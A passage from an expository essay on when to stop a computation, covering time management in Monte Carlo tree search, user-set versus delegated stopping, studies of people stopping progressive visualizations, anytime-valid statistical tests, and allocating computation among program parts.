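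The simplest rule gives each move a fixed fraction of the time that remains. With a fraction of one eightieth, the Go program Erica won 43.2 per cent of 500 games and used 27.2 seconds per game. With one twentieth, it used more time, 36.5 seconds per game, but won only 13.4 per cent, because it spent nearly two thirds of its time on the first 20 moves.

Three changes then raised the winning rate. Searching for less time on the opening moves brought it to 47.4 per cent. Erica then searched 50 per cent longer whenever the move it had tried most often wasn't the one with the highest score, which brought the rate to 54.6 per cent. Finally, Erica doubled its initial thinking time when it was losing, and won 60.0 per cent of its games. It now used 27.5 seconds per game, almost the same as with the simplest rule. A version that ran 1,000 simulated games for every move was about as strong, winning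 61 per cent of its games, but it took an average of 46.3 seconds, more than the clock allowed.

Only the change to the opening moves could have been fixed before the game. It accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and the other two changes, which depend on what happens during the search, account for the rest. (Each winning rate has a margin of about 2 percentage points, so the division is approximate.)

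A program can also save time by stopping early when further search can't change its choice. In *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Baier and Winands (2015) tested a rule that compares the two moves the program has tried most often. Suppose the program plans 10,000 simulated games for a move and has finished 7,000, of which 4,500 began with one move and 1,000 with the runner-up. Even if the remaining 3,000 all began with the runner-up, its total would reach only 4,000, so the program can stop and keep the saved time for later moves.

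In practice, only some of the remaining games would begin with the runner-up, so a riskier version assumes a smaller share and stops sooner, though it may occasionally miss a better move. The program can also plan longer searches from the start, since it will cut many of them short. With both refinements, early stopping was the most effective method Baier and Winands tested in each of five games: Go, Connect-4, Breakthrough, Othello and Catch the Lion.

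Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Stop* that such easy positions are common. In more than half of the positions they examined in Go and in a variant called NoGo, two minutes of search didn't change the move a neural network had suggested at the start. They trained a program to estimate how uncertain the current choice was and to stop searching when the uncertainty was low enough. Their NoGo player became 2.5 times as fast with a similar winning rate. When it used the same average amount of search as the original player, it won 61 per cent of the games between them.

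Fixing only the total time therefore loses much less utility than fixing the time for each part. In the earlier example, suppose the user has 100 problems, half easy and half hard, and allows 1,000 seconds of machine time for the whole batch. If the program can tell early in each run which kind it is solving, it can run for 3.9 seconds on each easy problem and 16.1 on each hard one. That uses exactly 1,000 seconds, and average utility is again 0.690. The user loses nothing by fixing the total in advance, because the differences between individual problems mostly cancel out in a large batch, which cannot happen with a single problem.

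### Who knows what

Choosing a good stopping time means weighing the harm from delay against the likely improvement from running longer. The user usually knows more about the harm from delay, while the program can usually measure progress more easily. To combine this knowledge, the user can set a time budget, watch the run and interrupt it, or use delegated stopping, which means telling the program how harmful delay is and letting it decide when to stop.

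| Information | User-set budget | User who watches | Delegated stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of time at the start | Used | Used | Used if the user can put a number on it |
| Usual progress on such problems | Used if there is a profile | Used if the user has experience | Used if there is a profile |
| Progress on this problem | Not used | Used as far as the display shows it | Used as far as the program can measure it |
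| A change in urgency during the run | Not used | Used | Used only if the user reports it |
| What the user has to do | Choose one number | Pay attention repeatedly | State the cost of time |

A budget is the least demanding arrangement, and it works well when problems are similar or the user can recognise the hard ones in advance. A dispatcher who knows that Mondays are difficult can allow more time then. In the example, a user who could always tell easy problems from hard ones would set 3.9 seconds for the easy ones and 16.1 for the hard ones, and would lose nothing by not watching.

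A user who watches can, in principle, combine all the information in the table. But watching takes attention, and people make characteristic mistakes when deciding whether to wait, so the 0.690 in the example is the most a watching user could get.

Delegated stopping gives the same 0.690 without constant attention if the program can measure quality and the user states the right penalty per second. The stated penalty doesn't have to be very accurate. If the true penalty is 0.02, average utility is 0.669 when the user states 0.01 and 0.656 when the user states 0.04. Both are higher than the 0.617 from the best single budget, even though that budget is based on the correct penalty. An error by a factor of four removes the advantage, with average utility falling to 0.620 if the stated penalty is too low and 0.512 if it is too high.

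Delegated stopping is weakest when circumstances change in a way the program can't observe. Suppose the program is five seconds into a hard problem when a customer telephones, and every further second now lowers the user's utility by 0.1 instead of 0.02. The best choice is to stop at once, which gives a utility of 0.29. If the program continues to 16.1 seconds because nobody has told it about the call, utility falls to −0.41. This loss of 0.70 is almost ten times the average gain from monitoring in the example. Even if such calls came during only one hard problem in five, and never during easy ones, they would reduce utility by an average of 0.07 per problem and cancel nearly all of that gain.

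Letting the user interrupt the program removes this loss as long as the user is there to do it. The program can then apply the stated cost of time in ordinary cases, and the user only has to act when something changes outside the program. If the user is away, a time limit can keep the program from running too long. With a limit of 20 seconds, the program could still stop at either ideal time in the example, and a faulty monitor of the kind Larson and Sandholm tested could waste at most 20 seconds on any problem.

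## Do people stop a computation at the right time?

A user who monitors a run benefits fully only if they stop it at the right time. The best-studied case of this decision is progressive data analysis. An analyst queries a large data set, and a program shows a rough answer almost at once, then refines it as it reads more data. Fekete, Fisher and Sedlmair (2024), in *Progressive Data Analysis*, treat the choice of how long to wait as an optimal stopping problem, in which the analyst weighs accuracy against time.

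Suppose an analyst at a shop asks for average spending in four regions. After a second, a chart shows four bars calculated from the first 1 per cent of sales. The analyst might stop because one region is already far ahead, or because she notices a mistake in her question, such as a filter that let in cancelled orders. Stopping for a mistake is an easy decision, since more data can't fix it. Deciding when a rough answer is good enough is harder.

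### Working with unfinished charts

In *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis*, Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues tested whether people can work with charts that are still changing. Participants explored tables of cars, wines and census records, each with 10,000 rows, and said aloud what they noticed. In one condition, the charts appeared almost immediately. In the second, they appeared only when complete, after 6 or 12 seconds. In the third, a rough chart appeared quickly and improved in ten steps over the same 6 or 12 seconds.

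People found about as many insights per minute with progressive charts as with immediate ones, although the researchers had expected immediate charts to do better. Progressive charts were also clearly better on almost every measure than charts that appeared only when complete. *Progressive Data Science* (2018) infers from this that a partial result every 1 to 5 seconds holds an analyst's attention about as well as an immediate one. The experiment updated its charts every 0.6 or 1.2 seconds, so the evidence for slower updates is weaker.

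This favours giving users partial results, but it doesn't show that they stop at the right time. Users never had to wait more than 12 seconds for the complete chart, so they had little to gain by stopping early.

### How early people stop

Patil, Richer and colleagues (2023) tested early decisions directly in *Studying Early Decision Making with Progressive Bar Charts*. People compared the values of bars that updated every second as a table loaded. Each bar showed the average of one column over the rows loaded so far. The bars were either plain or had 95 per cent confidence intervals, a short history of earlier values drawn as fading copies beside each bar, or both. Overall, people answered correctly 92 per cent of the time after seeing 18 per cent of the data, whichever design they used.

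Stopping that early can make sense because reading more rows brings diminishing returns when estimating an average. If the program reads the rows in random order, the standard error after a fraction f of them is proportional to √((1 − f)/f). A program that has read 18 per cent of the data must therefore reach 47 per cent to halve the error.

Whether 92 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the whole table takes 100 seconds to load and always gives the right answer. Stopping after 18 seconds saves 82 seconds but brings an 8 per cent chance of a mistake, so it is better than waiting if a mistake is less bad than losing 82/0.08 = 1,025 seconds, or about 17 minutes. That is easily true for an analyst deciding which chart to open next, but one deciding which warehouse to close should wait, because a mistake would do far more harm.

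Procopio, Mosca and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Progressive Visualization*, looked for conditions under which people stop at the wrong time. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant watched a chart of five bars that updated every second and became almost exact after two minutes, and pressed a button when ready to answer. Some questions were about one bar, some were about two, and some asked for the largest or smallest of all five.

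Across the four main experiments, participants stopped after 14 seconds on average, and none waited the full two minutes. Their answers about one or two bars had an average error of 11 to 14 per cent. When asked for the largest or smallest bar, they picked the wrong one about 10 per cent of the time.

That may look impatient, but the pay made it reasonable. Participants earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct answer. Waiting another 106 seconds to remove a 10 per cent chance of error would have earned them 2.5 cents on average, or less than a dollar an hour. (They didn't know that the chart would settle after two minutes, so they couldn't have done this calculation themselves.)

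Each experiment examined a different way in which people might go wrong.

| Possible source of error | Participants | Effect on accuracy | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fluctuation in the bars and their error ranges | 352 | None found | Slower only when comparing all five bars |
| A false pattern that lasts five seconds | 216 | Error rates as high as 40 to 50 per cent in some cases | Slower only when comparing all five bars |
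| Controls for directing the computation towards some bars | 33 | No loss found | Slower for people who used the controls |
| A remark about last year's result | 133 | None found | No effect beyond that of using the controls |

The first experiment is the strongest evidence for letting users decide. People were as accurate when the bars jumped by up to 20 per cent in either direction as when they jumped by 5. Procopio and colleagues suggest that participants watched the bars for a while and estimated the average by eye.

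The second experiment is the strongest evidence against it. The chart showed the same misleading pattern for five seconds, and averaging by eye doesn't help when every value is wrong in the same direction. The pattern did the most harm when it appeared early and less when it appeared later. If ten more seconds would have cut the error rate from 45 per cent to 10, waiting would have paid more than $30 an hour, so these participants did stop too soon. On two of the three kinds of question they were also less confident than usual, which suggests some of them noticed a problem and answered anyway.

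False patterns also occur in practice. Databases often store similar records next to each other, so a program that reads a few blocks at a time may get mostly one kind of record at first.

People's confidence is a poor guide to when they should stop. In the first experiment, people who took longer were more accurate on all three kinds of question. But they were no more confident, and on questions about two bars they were clearly less confident.

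The controls in the third experiment let people choose which computations to run as well as when to stop. For a question about one bar, the best setting was "high" for that bar and "off" for the other four. Procopio and colleagues scored each participant's distance from the best setting. Leaving the controls alone gave a score of 4.0 on these questions, and participants averaged 3.3, only about a sixth of the possible improvement. For questions about all five bars, it was best to leave the controls alone, but people used them in 45 per cent of cases. These figures are rough, with only 33 participants, but they suggest that people are better at deciding when to stop than at choosing what to compute.

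The remark about last year ("Part A sold the fewest in 2017. Did it in 2018?") had little effect. People directed the computation towards the bar named in the remark in only 6 per cent of cases, and in those cases they answered correctly about as often as everyone else.

### Progress, stability and certainty

A display can make some of these errors less likely. Angelini, May and colleagues (2019), in *On Quality Indicators for Progressive Visual Analytics*, distinguish three things to show a user. Progress is the share of the work the program has done. Stability describes how much the result still changes between updates. Certainty describes how far the final result could differ from the current one, for instance with a confidence interval.

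Most people know how to read a progress bar, but it shows little about how accurate the result is. Suppose a program is estimating the share of customers who bought something last month, the true share is near 50 per cent, and the bar is at 10 per cent. With a table of 1,000 rows, the program has read 100, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 10 million rows, it has read a million, and the margin is less than a tenth of a point.

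The same 10 per cent also means different things for different questions about the same table. If the rows are arranged randomly, a user who wants the largest single order has only a 10 per cent chance that the program has already read it, even among 10 million rows. In this one case, the progress bar shows the probability that the answer is final.

In optimisation, progress through a run is even less closely related to the quality of the solution. In the power-grid example, the solver found the best solution less than halfway through its run. Progress mainly helps a user judge how long the rest of the run will take.

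Stability can mislead too. Angelini and colleagues measure the stability of an average as

|mean now − previous mean| / previous mean,

so a small value means a stable result. But a running average settles down even if the new data disagree with the old. If 99 blocks of data have an average of 50 and the next block has an average of 60, the overall average only moves to 50.1. The display would show a change of 0.2 per cent and hide the fact that the latest block was 20 per cent higher than the others. It is therefore better to compare the blocks with each other, or to run the computation on two separate samples and see whether they agree.

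Certainty comes closest to what the user needs, but it is the hardest to calculate. Angelini and colleagues point out that when a clustering program sorts data into groups, nobody knows in advance what the best grouping is. The program can settle on an answer without having found the best grouping, so the user still can't tell how good the answer is.

A confidence interval has a different weakness, because it normally assumes that the program reads the data in random order. Fekete and colleagues show why this matters with the example of vote counting in an American presidential election. Suppose the districts that report first hold 40 per cent of the votes and give candidate A 60 per cent, while the remaining districts give A 40 per cent. A leads comfortably for much of the night but finishes with 48 per cent. With a million votes counted, an interval that assumes random order would put A's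 final share within about a tenth of a percentage point of 60 per cent. The best remedy is to shuffle the data before the run or, where that is impossible, as with votes, to show which parts are still missing.

For most estimates, a display should probably show the current value with an interval and a few recent values, and use the progress bar only for the remaining time. In Patil and colleagues' study, history alone worked about as well as confidence intervals alone, and participants' comments favoured the designs that showed history.

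### Stopping when a result looks good

*Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes a display for studies that repeat one analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices, such as which outliers to drop. The display plots the average effect over time with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The paper suggests that users might move on when the trend is stable and the interval is narrow and excludes zero. But an ordinary 95 per cent interval is reliable only if the user chooses when to look without regard to the results.

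The problem is easiest to see in an A/B test, in which a website shows one version of a page to half its visitors and another version to the rest. An ordinary test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions are equally good. A user who sets the number of visitors in advance and declares a difference when p is 0.05 or less will raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of tests where the versions are equally good. A user who watches the p-value and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 risks another false alarm at every look.

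If there is no difference and the user keeps checking indefinitely, the probability of a false alarm tends to 100 per cent. Suppose the user looks each time the amount of data has grown a hundredfold. The old data then make up only 1 per cent of the total, so each look has an almost independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. After 14 looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95^14, or 51 per cent, and it keeps rising with further looks. Looks that are closer together share more data, so each adds less to the probability. Ten evenly spaced looks give about 19 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if they were independent.

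*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that constantly checking a test more than doubles the false alarm rate by 10,000 observations. The increase can be much larger, depending on how early and how often the user checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes simulated surveys in which people chose between political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate had any effect. Checking an ordinary test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave a false alarm in about 35 per cent of surveys. In a longer simulation with 1,479 checks and up to 100 million respondents, the rate was over 90 per cent.

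Fekete and colleagues warn that analysts who expect a particular result may stop a computation when the data happen to support it, without noticing that they are doing so.

Stopping because a result looks good can be misleading when the result is a noisy estimate. If a user stops an A/B test because the new page is ahead by 8 per cent, the true difference is probably smaller, because the user was more likely to stop when chance had inflated the lead. Stopping a route planner because the tour has fallen to 1,080 km doesn't cause this error, since the tour really is that long.

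### Results that stay valid whenever the user stops

A test with a fixed number of observations resembles a contract algorithm, since its guarantee holds only at the sample size chosen in advance. Anytime-valid tests, which are more like interruptible algorithms, keep a running score of the evidence that grows like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim of no effect.

A gambler suspects that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and starts betting with €1. Each head multiplies the gambler's money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, the two factors average 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The probability of ever reaching €20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the gambler could plan to quit at €20 and gain on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

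The user can therefore declare the coin unfair whenever the score reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts. Statisticians call such a score an e-process. For a false alarm rate of α, the guarantee is

Pr(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α if there is no effect.

Dividing 1 by the score and capping the result at 1 gives an always-valid p-value. Johari and colleagues define this as a p-value whose probability of being s or less when the user stops is at most s, for every s and every rule for choosing when to stop from the data seen so far. The user can stop because the result looks good, because the budget has run out or for an unrelated reason.

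A confidence sequence does the same for intervals. At each moment it gives the interval of values that the scores haven't yet ruled out for the unknown quantity, and with 95 per cent probability every one of these intervals contains the true value. An ordinary 95 per cent interval has that probability only at a single time chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, a user can safely stop when the current interval excludes zero or is narrow enough to act on.

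In practice nobody knows in advance which bias to test for, such as 60 per cent heads, so Johari and colleagues' method averages the scores for many possible sizes of effect, giving more weight to those that seem likely. The weights don't need to be accurate. Setting them for effects ten times too large or too small lengthens the average test by less than 5 per cent, though an error by a factor of 1,000 doubles its length.

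### What the guarantee costs

After 100 flips with 60 heads, the gambler's score is 7.5, so the always-valid p-value is 0.13, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary one-sided test. If heads keep coming up at that rate, the score reaches 20 after about 149 flips, while the ordinary test would have needed a sample of only about 68. To be free to stop at any time, the user needs more data or, if the amount of data is fixed, has to accept a wider interval.

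In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) compared confidence sequences with ordinary tests for a service run by the software company Adobe. To detect an effect with the same probability, a confidence sequence needed two to three times as much data as an ordinary test with the right sample size. In 2,089 real A/B tests, the ordinary method with repeated looks found a difference in 901, and the confidence sequence didn't confirm 308 of these, about a third. Some of the 308 were probably real effects that the confidence sequence missed because its intervals are wider, so a third is an upper estimate of how often repeated looks misled users there.

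Molitor and colleagues give a similar comparison for a survey in which 18,021 Europeans chose between pairs of hypothetical asylum seekers. At the end of the survey, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and confidence sequences excluded it for 20. But the effect of a person's reason for migrating was already clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria was clear after about 5,800. A researcher interested only in the reason for migrating could have stopped after 2 per cent of the survey.

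The ordinary test needs less data than an anytime-valid test only if researchers choose its sample size well, which requires a good guess at the size of the effect. They often plan for a small effect to be safe. In simulations by Molitor and colleagues, stopping early with an anytime-valid test saved over 20 per cent of the planned sample when the true effect was a quarter larger than planned for, and about 65 per cent when it was twice as large.

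As with contract schedules, it helps to forecast the stopping time. The method has a setting that makes the intervals narrowest at one chosen sample size, and the user must fix it before looking at any data. If the user stops much earlier or later than that size, the intervals are somewhat wider than they could have been, but they remain valid.

None of this helps if the data arrive in a misleading order. On election night, a confidence sequence that assumed the votes arrived in random order would have been as wrong about candidate A as an ordinary interval.

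### When watching is worth a person's time

Participants in these experiments had nothing else to do while a chart improved. Watching a run that takes seconds is almost no burden, because the user is waiting anyway, but every look at a run that takes hours interrupts other work.

Suppose each look costs a, the run costs c per hour, and it typically produces a good enough answer after L hours, though the user can't predict exactly when. Looking every s hours means about L/s looks, and on average the run continues for s/2 hours after it should have stopped. The total cost of looking and of running too long is about

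aL/s + cs/2,

which is lowest when s = √(2aL/c). If a look takes a minute of someone's time at €60 an hour, it costs €1. For a run that costs €4 an hour and is usually good enough after 8 hours, the best interval is 2 hours, and the total is €8. Leaving the same run alone until a 24-hour limit would waste 16 hours of computing, or €64.

If each look costs €4, because people need time to get back to what they were doing, the best interval is 4 hours and the total is €16, so watching is still worthwhile. But if the run costs only 4 cents an hour on a machine that nobody else needs, leaving it until the limit wastes 64 cents, less than a single one-minute look costs. The user should then set a limit and not check the run, unless someone is waiting for the answer.

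One person can't monitor many runs this way. With a one-minute look at each run every 2 hours, 30 runs take up a quarter of a person's time and 120 take up all of it. Existing tools offer little help. *ProGram* (Jung and Jo, 2026) surveyed 18 progressive analysis systems and found that only 10 could run several independent queries at once, and only three of those let users prioritize one query over another.

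Alerts reduce how often the user has to check on runs. If each run notifies the user when its interval is narrow enough, or when its result hasn't changed for an hour, 120 runs of 8 hours each need about 15 checks an hour instead of 60. An automatic monitor could stop routine runs without the user's input.

However, an alert that goes off when an ordinary test first becomes significant automates the trap. Among 100 A/B tests with no real differences, checked as often as in Molitor and colleagues' simulation, it would produce about 35 false alarms. Anytime-valid tests would produce at most 5 on average. To keep the probability of any false alarm among the 100 tests below 5 per cent, the user can raise the threshold for each score from 20 to 2,000. The coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time then needs about 378 flips to reach the threshold, instead of 149.

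## How much control stays inside the program?

A user who gives a program 8 seconds decides only when the computing ends. The program still chooses which step to perform next and how to divide the 8 seconds among its parts. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) compares a program that has a fixed budget with one that is penalized for each step and decides when to stop. They stop for different reasons, but until then both have to determine which computation would most improve the final decision.

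### Dividing a total between two parts

Suppose an automated repair system diagnoses a fault and then plans the repair. The diagnosis is right with probability 1 − e^(−t₁) after t₁ seconds. The planner finds a repair that works with probability 1 − e^(−0.25t₂) after t₂ seconds, so it improves a quarter as fast. A good repair for the wrong fault is useless, so the quality of the whole is the product:

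Q = (1 − e^(−t₁))(1 − e^(−0.25t₂)).

If each part gets 4 of the 8 seconds, quality is 0.98 × 0.63, or 0.62. At that point more diagnosis would raise the product by about 2 per cent per second, and more planning would raise it by about 15 per cent, so the system should move time from diagnosis to planning. The best division makes the two rates equal:

1/(e^(t₁) − 1) = 0.25/(e^(0.25t₂) − 1).

That gives about 2.5 seconds to diagnosis and 5.5 to planning, for a quality of 0.69. The user waits 8 seconds with either split, but an equal split would need 9.4 seconds to reach the same quality.

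The division of time doesn't need to be exact. Giving the diagnosis 2 or 3 seconds lowers quality by less than 0.02, but giving it 6 seconds reduces quality to 0.39.

A better total would also help. If each second costs the user 0.02, utility depends on both choices.

| Total time | Equal split | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.461 | 0.526 |
| 12 seconds | 0.535 | 0.614 |
| Best total for that split (14.8 or 13.8 seconds) | 0.546 | 0.621 |

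If the user allowed 8 seconds, finding the best total adds 0.086 and finding the best split adds 0.065. If the user allowed 12 seconds, the best total adds only 0.011 and the best split adds 0.079. The system's share of the possible gain therefore depends on how well the user chose the total.

The right way to split the time depends on the total. If the user allots 8 seconds but interrupts after 5, quality is 0.42, compared with 0.46 if the time had been split for a 5-second run. If the user interrupts after 2.5 seconds, the planner hasn't started and the user gets no result, although splitting the time for a 2.5-second run could have reached 0.20.

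### Larger systems

Zilberstein uses "compilation" for the general problem of finding the best way to divide each possible total time among the parts, given their profiles, and with it the profile of the whole system. The problem is NP-complete, and his proof starts from a packing puzzle. A hiker has a weight limit and wants the most valuable load, but some items are useless without others, such as a stove without fuel. Parts of a program can behave like these items, with seconds as weight and quality as value, if each contributes only after a certain number of seconds and needs results from other parts. A fast method for every compilation problem would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. The puzzle remains hard even when all the weights are small whole numbers, so measuring time in coarse slices doesn't remove the difficulty.

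Many real systems have a simpler structure. Suppose ten parts run in sequence and the system divides 8 seconds among them in tenths of a second. There are about 640 billion ways to do that. Local compilation avoids trying most of them by combining the first two parts into one profile, then adding the third part to that profile, and so on. The nine steps take about 3,300 trials each, or roughly 30,000 in all.

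Local compilation gives the best answer under the three conditions mentioned earlier, each of which has a practical reason:

- Better input must never make a part's output worse. For each total, the method keeps only the division that gives the best intermediate result, which would be a mistake if a later part could do better with a worse one.
- No part may have many inputs. A part with one input allows 81 ways of dividing the 8 seconds between the two, but a part with five inputs allows 33 million.
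- Each result must go to only one other part. If a robot processes a camera image once and uses it both to detect obstacles and to find its position, the best plan for the first task might give the image 1 second and the best plan for the second might give it 4.

A system with one shared part can work around the last condition by trying all 81 possible times for that part and compiling the rest separately for each. With three shared parts, this takes more than half a million compilations. Zilberstein developed faster approximate methods, but they don't guarantee the best division of time.

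To divide the remaining time again whenever a part finishes, the system needs a profile for every set of parts that might remain, so a system of five parts needs five profiles.

When the qualities of the parts multiply, a poor first result reduces the value of all later work by the same factor. The best way to divide the remaining time therefore stays the same, but less time is worth spending in total. In the repair example, planning takes 10.0 seconds under the best total and split. If the diagnosis turns out to have only an even chance of being right, and the system can't return to it, planning should stop after 7.3 seconds. A system with a fixed total can only report this information to the user.

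Compilation normally produces a contract algorithm. Zilberstein reports that converting it to an interruptible one slowed a two-part diagnostic program by a factor of about 2, well below the worst case of 4.

### Choosing the next step

A program can use the value of computation to rank the steps it might take next, as well as to decide when to stop. Suppose a chess program rates move A at 0.5 pawns, B at 0.4 and C at −1, and has time to examine one of them further.

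- Examining B will change its rating to 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability. In the second case the program switches to B and gains 0.2, so the step is worth 0.1 on average.
- Examining A will change its rating to 0.3 or 0.7. In the first case the program switches to B and gains 0.1, so the step is worth 0.05.
- Examining C will change its rating to −2 or 0. The program plays A either way, so the step is worth nothing, although C is the move it knows least about.

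In general, the value of a step is

E[rating of the best move after the step] − rating of the best move now.

If the user has fixed the total computing time, the program doesn't need to subtract a penalty for the time each step takes, at least when all steps take equally long. It only has to find the step with the largest value.

A program that always picked the most informative step would sometimes choose badly. Tuisov proves that the most informative step can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. For example, learning a fact that has even odds of being true and affects €1 gives one bit of information and is worth 50 cents. Learning a fact that has a 10 per cent chance of being true and affects €1,000 gives less than half a bit but is worth €100.

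The program can't give each step a permanent score either, because a step's value depends on the alternatives. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes a choice among an option worth −1.5 or 1.5, an option worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a safe option of known value. Checking the first option gains 0.25 on average whether the safe option is worth 0 or 1. Checking the second gains nothing on average if the safe option is worth 0, but 0.375 if it is worth 1.

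Calculating the exact value of a step means considering everything the program might do afterwards, which is generally as hard as the original problem. A common shortcut is to treat each step as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this assumption successfully in an Othello-playing program, though they showed that it doesn't hold in general.

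Valuing each step by whether it alone could change the choice fails badly in Monte Carlo tree search, where each step is one simulated game. If move A has won 60 of 100 simulated games and move B has won 50 of 100, one more win takes B to 51 of 101, still far behind. No single game can change the choice, so the program gives every step a value of zero and has no basis for choosing which game to simulate next. Letting the user control the total number of games keeps the program from stopping too soon but doesn't help it choose among them.

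*VOI-aware MCTS* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) estimates the value of information (VOI) from spending the whole remaining budget on one move. The estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the program would switch to a different move, multiplied by an upper limit on the gain from switching. The program ranks the moves by this estimate, simulates a game with the top one, then ranks them again.

The usual alternative is UCT, a selection rule that adds a bonus to each move's average result, with a larger bonus for moves the program has tried less often. Its formula comes from the problem of playing several slot machines, where the payout from every pull counts. In a search, only the move the program finally plays counts. Suppose one move has won 90 of 100 simulated games and its only rival has won 10 of 25. With a standard setting, UCT tries the leader again. A rule based on value tries the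 rival, because another win for the leader wouldn't change which move the program plays.

The best next step can also depend on how much of the budget remains. Suppose step A gains 0.1, while step B gains nothing but makes possible step C, which gains 0.3. With one step left, the program should take A, and with two left, it should take B and then C. A user who states the total budget therefore helps the program select steps as well as allocate the budget.

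### Tests with a fixed budget

If every program has to use the same number of steps, any difference in results comes from how it selects them. Hay and colleagues tested this on problems with 25 options, each with an unknown probability of success. The program took a fixed number of samples, between 200 and 2,000, and then chose an option. Its loss was the difference between the best option's probability and the chosen option's probability. Over 10,000 trials for each budget, selecting samples by estimated value did considerably better at every budget than UCB1, the slot-machine rule behind UCT. Tolpin and Shimony found the same with 32 options and budgets of 32 to 1,024 samples.

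Uniform selection, which gives every option the same number of samples, is a simpler standard of comparison. If only two of 25 options are serious candidates, a program that knew which two could sample only those, and uniform selection would need 12.5 times as many samples in total to compare them equally well. A real program has to use some of its samples to find the candidates, so its advantage is smaller.

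Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, analysed a rule that gives half the samples to the option that currently looks best and divides the rest equally among the others. With 32 options, this rule needs about a third fewer samples than uniform selection to give the same guarantee, judging by their upper bounds on the loss. With very many options, it needs half as many. Actual losses may differ from these bounds. For example, UCB1 usually does better than uniform selection in practice, although its best known guarantee is weaker.

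Uniform selection sometimes doesn't improve, however long the user waits. Tolpin and Shimony built search trees in which a first move leads to a choice between a good second move and a bad one. If the two are worth 0.9 and 0.1, the first move is worth 0.9, because a sensible player would choose the good one. Uniform selection tries both equally often and rates the first move at 0.5. It gives the same rating to a first move whose continuations are worth 0.6 and 0.4, so its ratings don't show which first move is better. In these trees, a rule based on estimated value had a lower loss than UCT and two simpler improvements on it.

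The trees were designed to defeat uniform selection, so the result shows how much selection can matter, not how much it usually does. The other test, steering a boat across a lake in changing winds, was more natural. It compared UCT with versions that used a different rule for the first move of each simulated trip and UCT for the rest. With the same number of simulated trips, the changed versions found better routes and depended less on careful tuning. The difference grew with the size of the lake. *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a separate study, reran one of these versions on the sailing problem and confirmed the improvement.

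All these experiments count samples, whereas a user normally sets a limit in seconds. Estimating the value of every step also takes time. That extra time hardly matters when each sample is a long simulation, but a simple rule might perform better if samples are very quick.

### When the program can also stop early

Hay and colleagues also ran the 25-option test with a penalty for each sample and let the programs decide when to stop. Their "blinkered" rule, which evaluates taking any number of further samples but only of one option at a time, did best. Even with a good stopping rule, UCB1 did worse, which they attribute to its choice of samples.

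In the same test, a program that valued each step as if it were the last also did badly, for the opposite reason. It soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice, and stopped. Reducing the penalty for each sample then hardly helped. Hay and colleagues proved that this rule never continues when the ideal program would stop, so its only stopping errors are to stop too early. A user could correct some of these errors by setting a reasonable minimum number of samples.

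Their experiment in 9-by-9 Go does not separate the gain from choosing which games to simulate from the gain from deciding when to stop. A program that chose simulated games by estimated value played 1,000 games against UCT at each of several budgets. With 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 64 per cent. The program also stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulated game fell below a threshold, and saved the rest of its budget for later moves. UCT could save unused simulations too, but kept its original stopping rule.

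Hay and colleagues report that stopping early and saving the unused simulations for later moves improved the value-based program substantially, so selection can't account for the whole result. The benefit was greatest at medium budgets. Stopping early on a small budget leaves moves poorly examined, and on a large budget the saved simulations add little later. Tolpin and Shimony describe Go matches in which both programs used the same average number of simulations, and the value-based one won for most budgets. It therefore didn't win by using more simulations overall, but it might still have gained by using more on some moves than on others.

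The largest savings come from Othello. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, Russell (2013) tested the program MGSS2 against alpha-beta search, a standard method that examines all moves to a fixed depth except those it can prove irrelevant. Both used the same function to evaluate positions.

| Alpha-beta's depth | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
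|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 half-moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 half-moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

A score of 6 to 2 over eight games could easily be luck, but MGSS2 played at least as well as alpha-beta while examining about one sixtieth as many positions. It spent extra time choosing each position, so the saving in time was probably smaller. Unlike alpha-beta, MGSS2 chooses the step with the highest value and stops when no step is worth the time it would take.

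Stopping early on easy moves probably explains only part of the saving. Even if MGSS2 had needed no search on nine moves out of ten, that would explain a factor of ten and leave a factor of six unexplained. However, alpha-beta may not have needed to search six half-moves deep to play about as well, in which case a better stopping rule would have helped it a great deal. Russell's test can't settle this because it included neither a version of alpha-beta that stops early nor a version of MGSS2 with a fixed budget.

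### Is selection worth more than stopping?

The tests with fixed budgets show that better selection helps, but they don't measure the benefit of better stopping on the same problems. These experiments therefore don't establish that selection matters more than stopping, which would be a reason to think that a user loses little by taking over the stopping decision.

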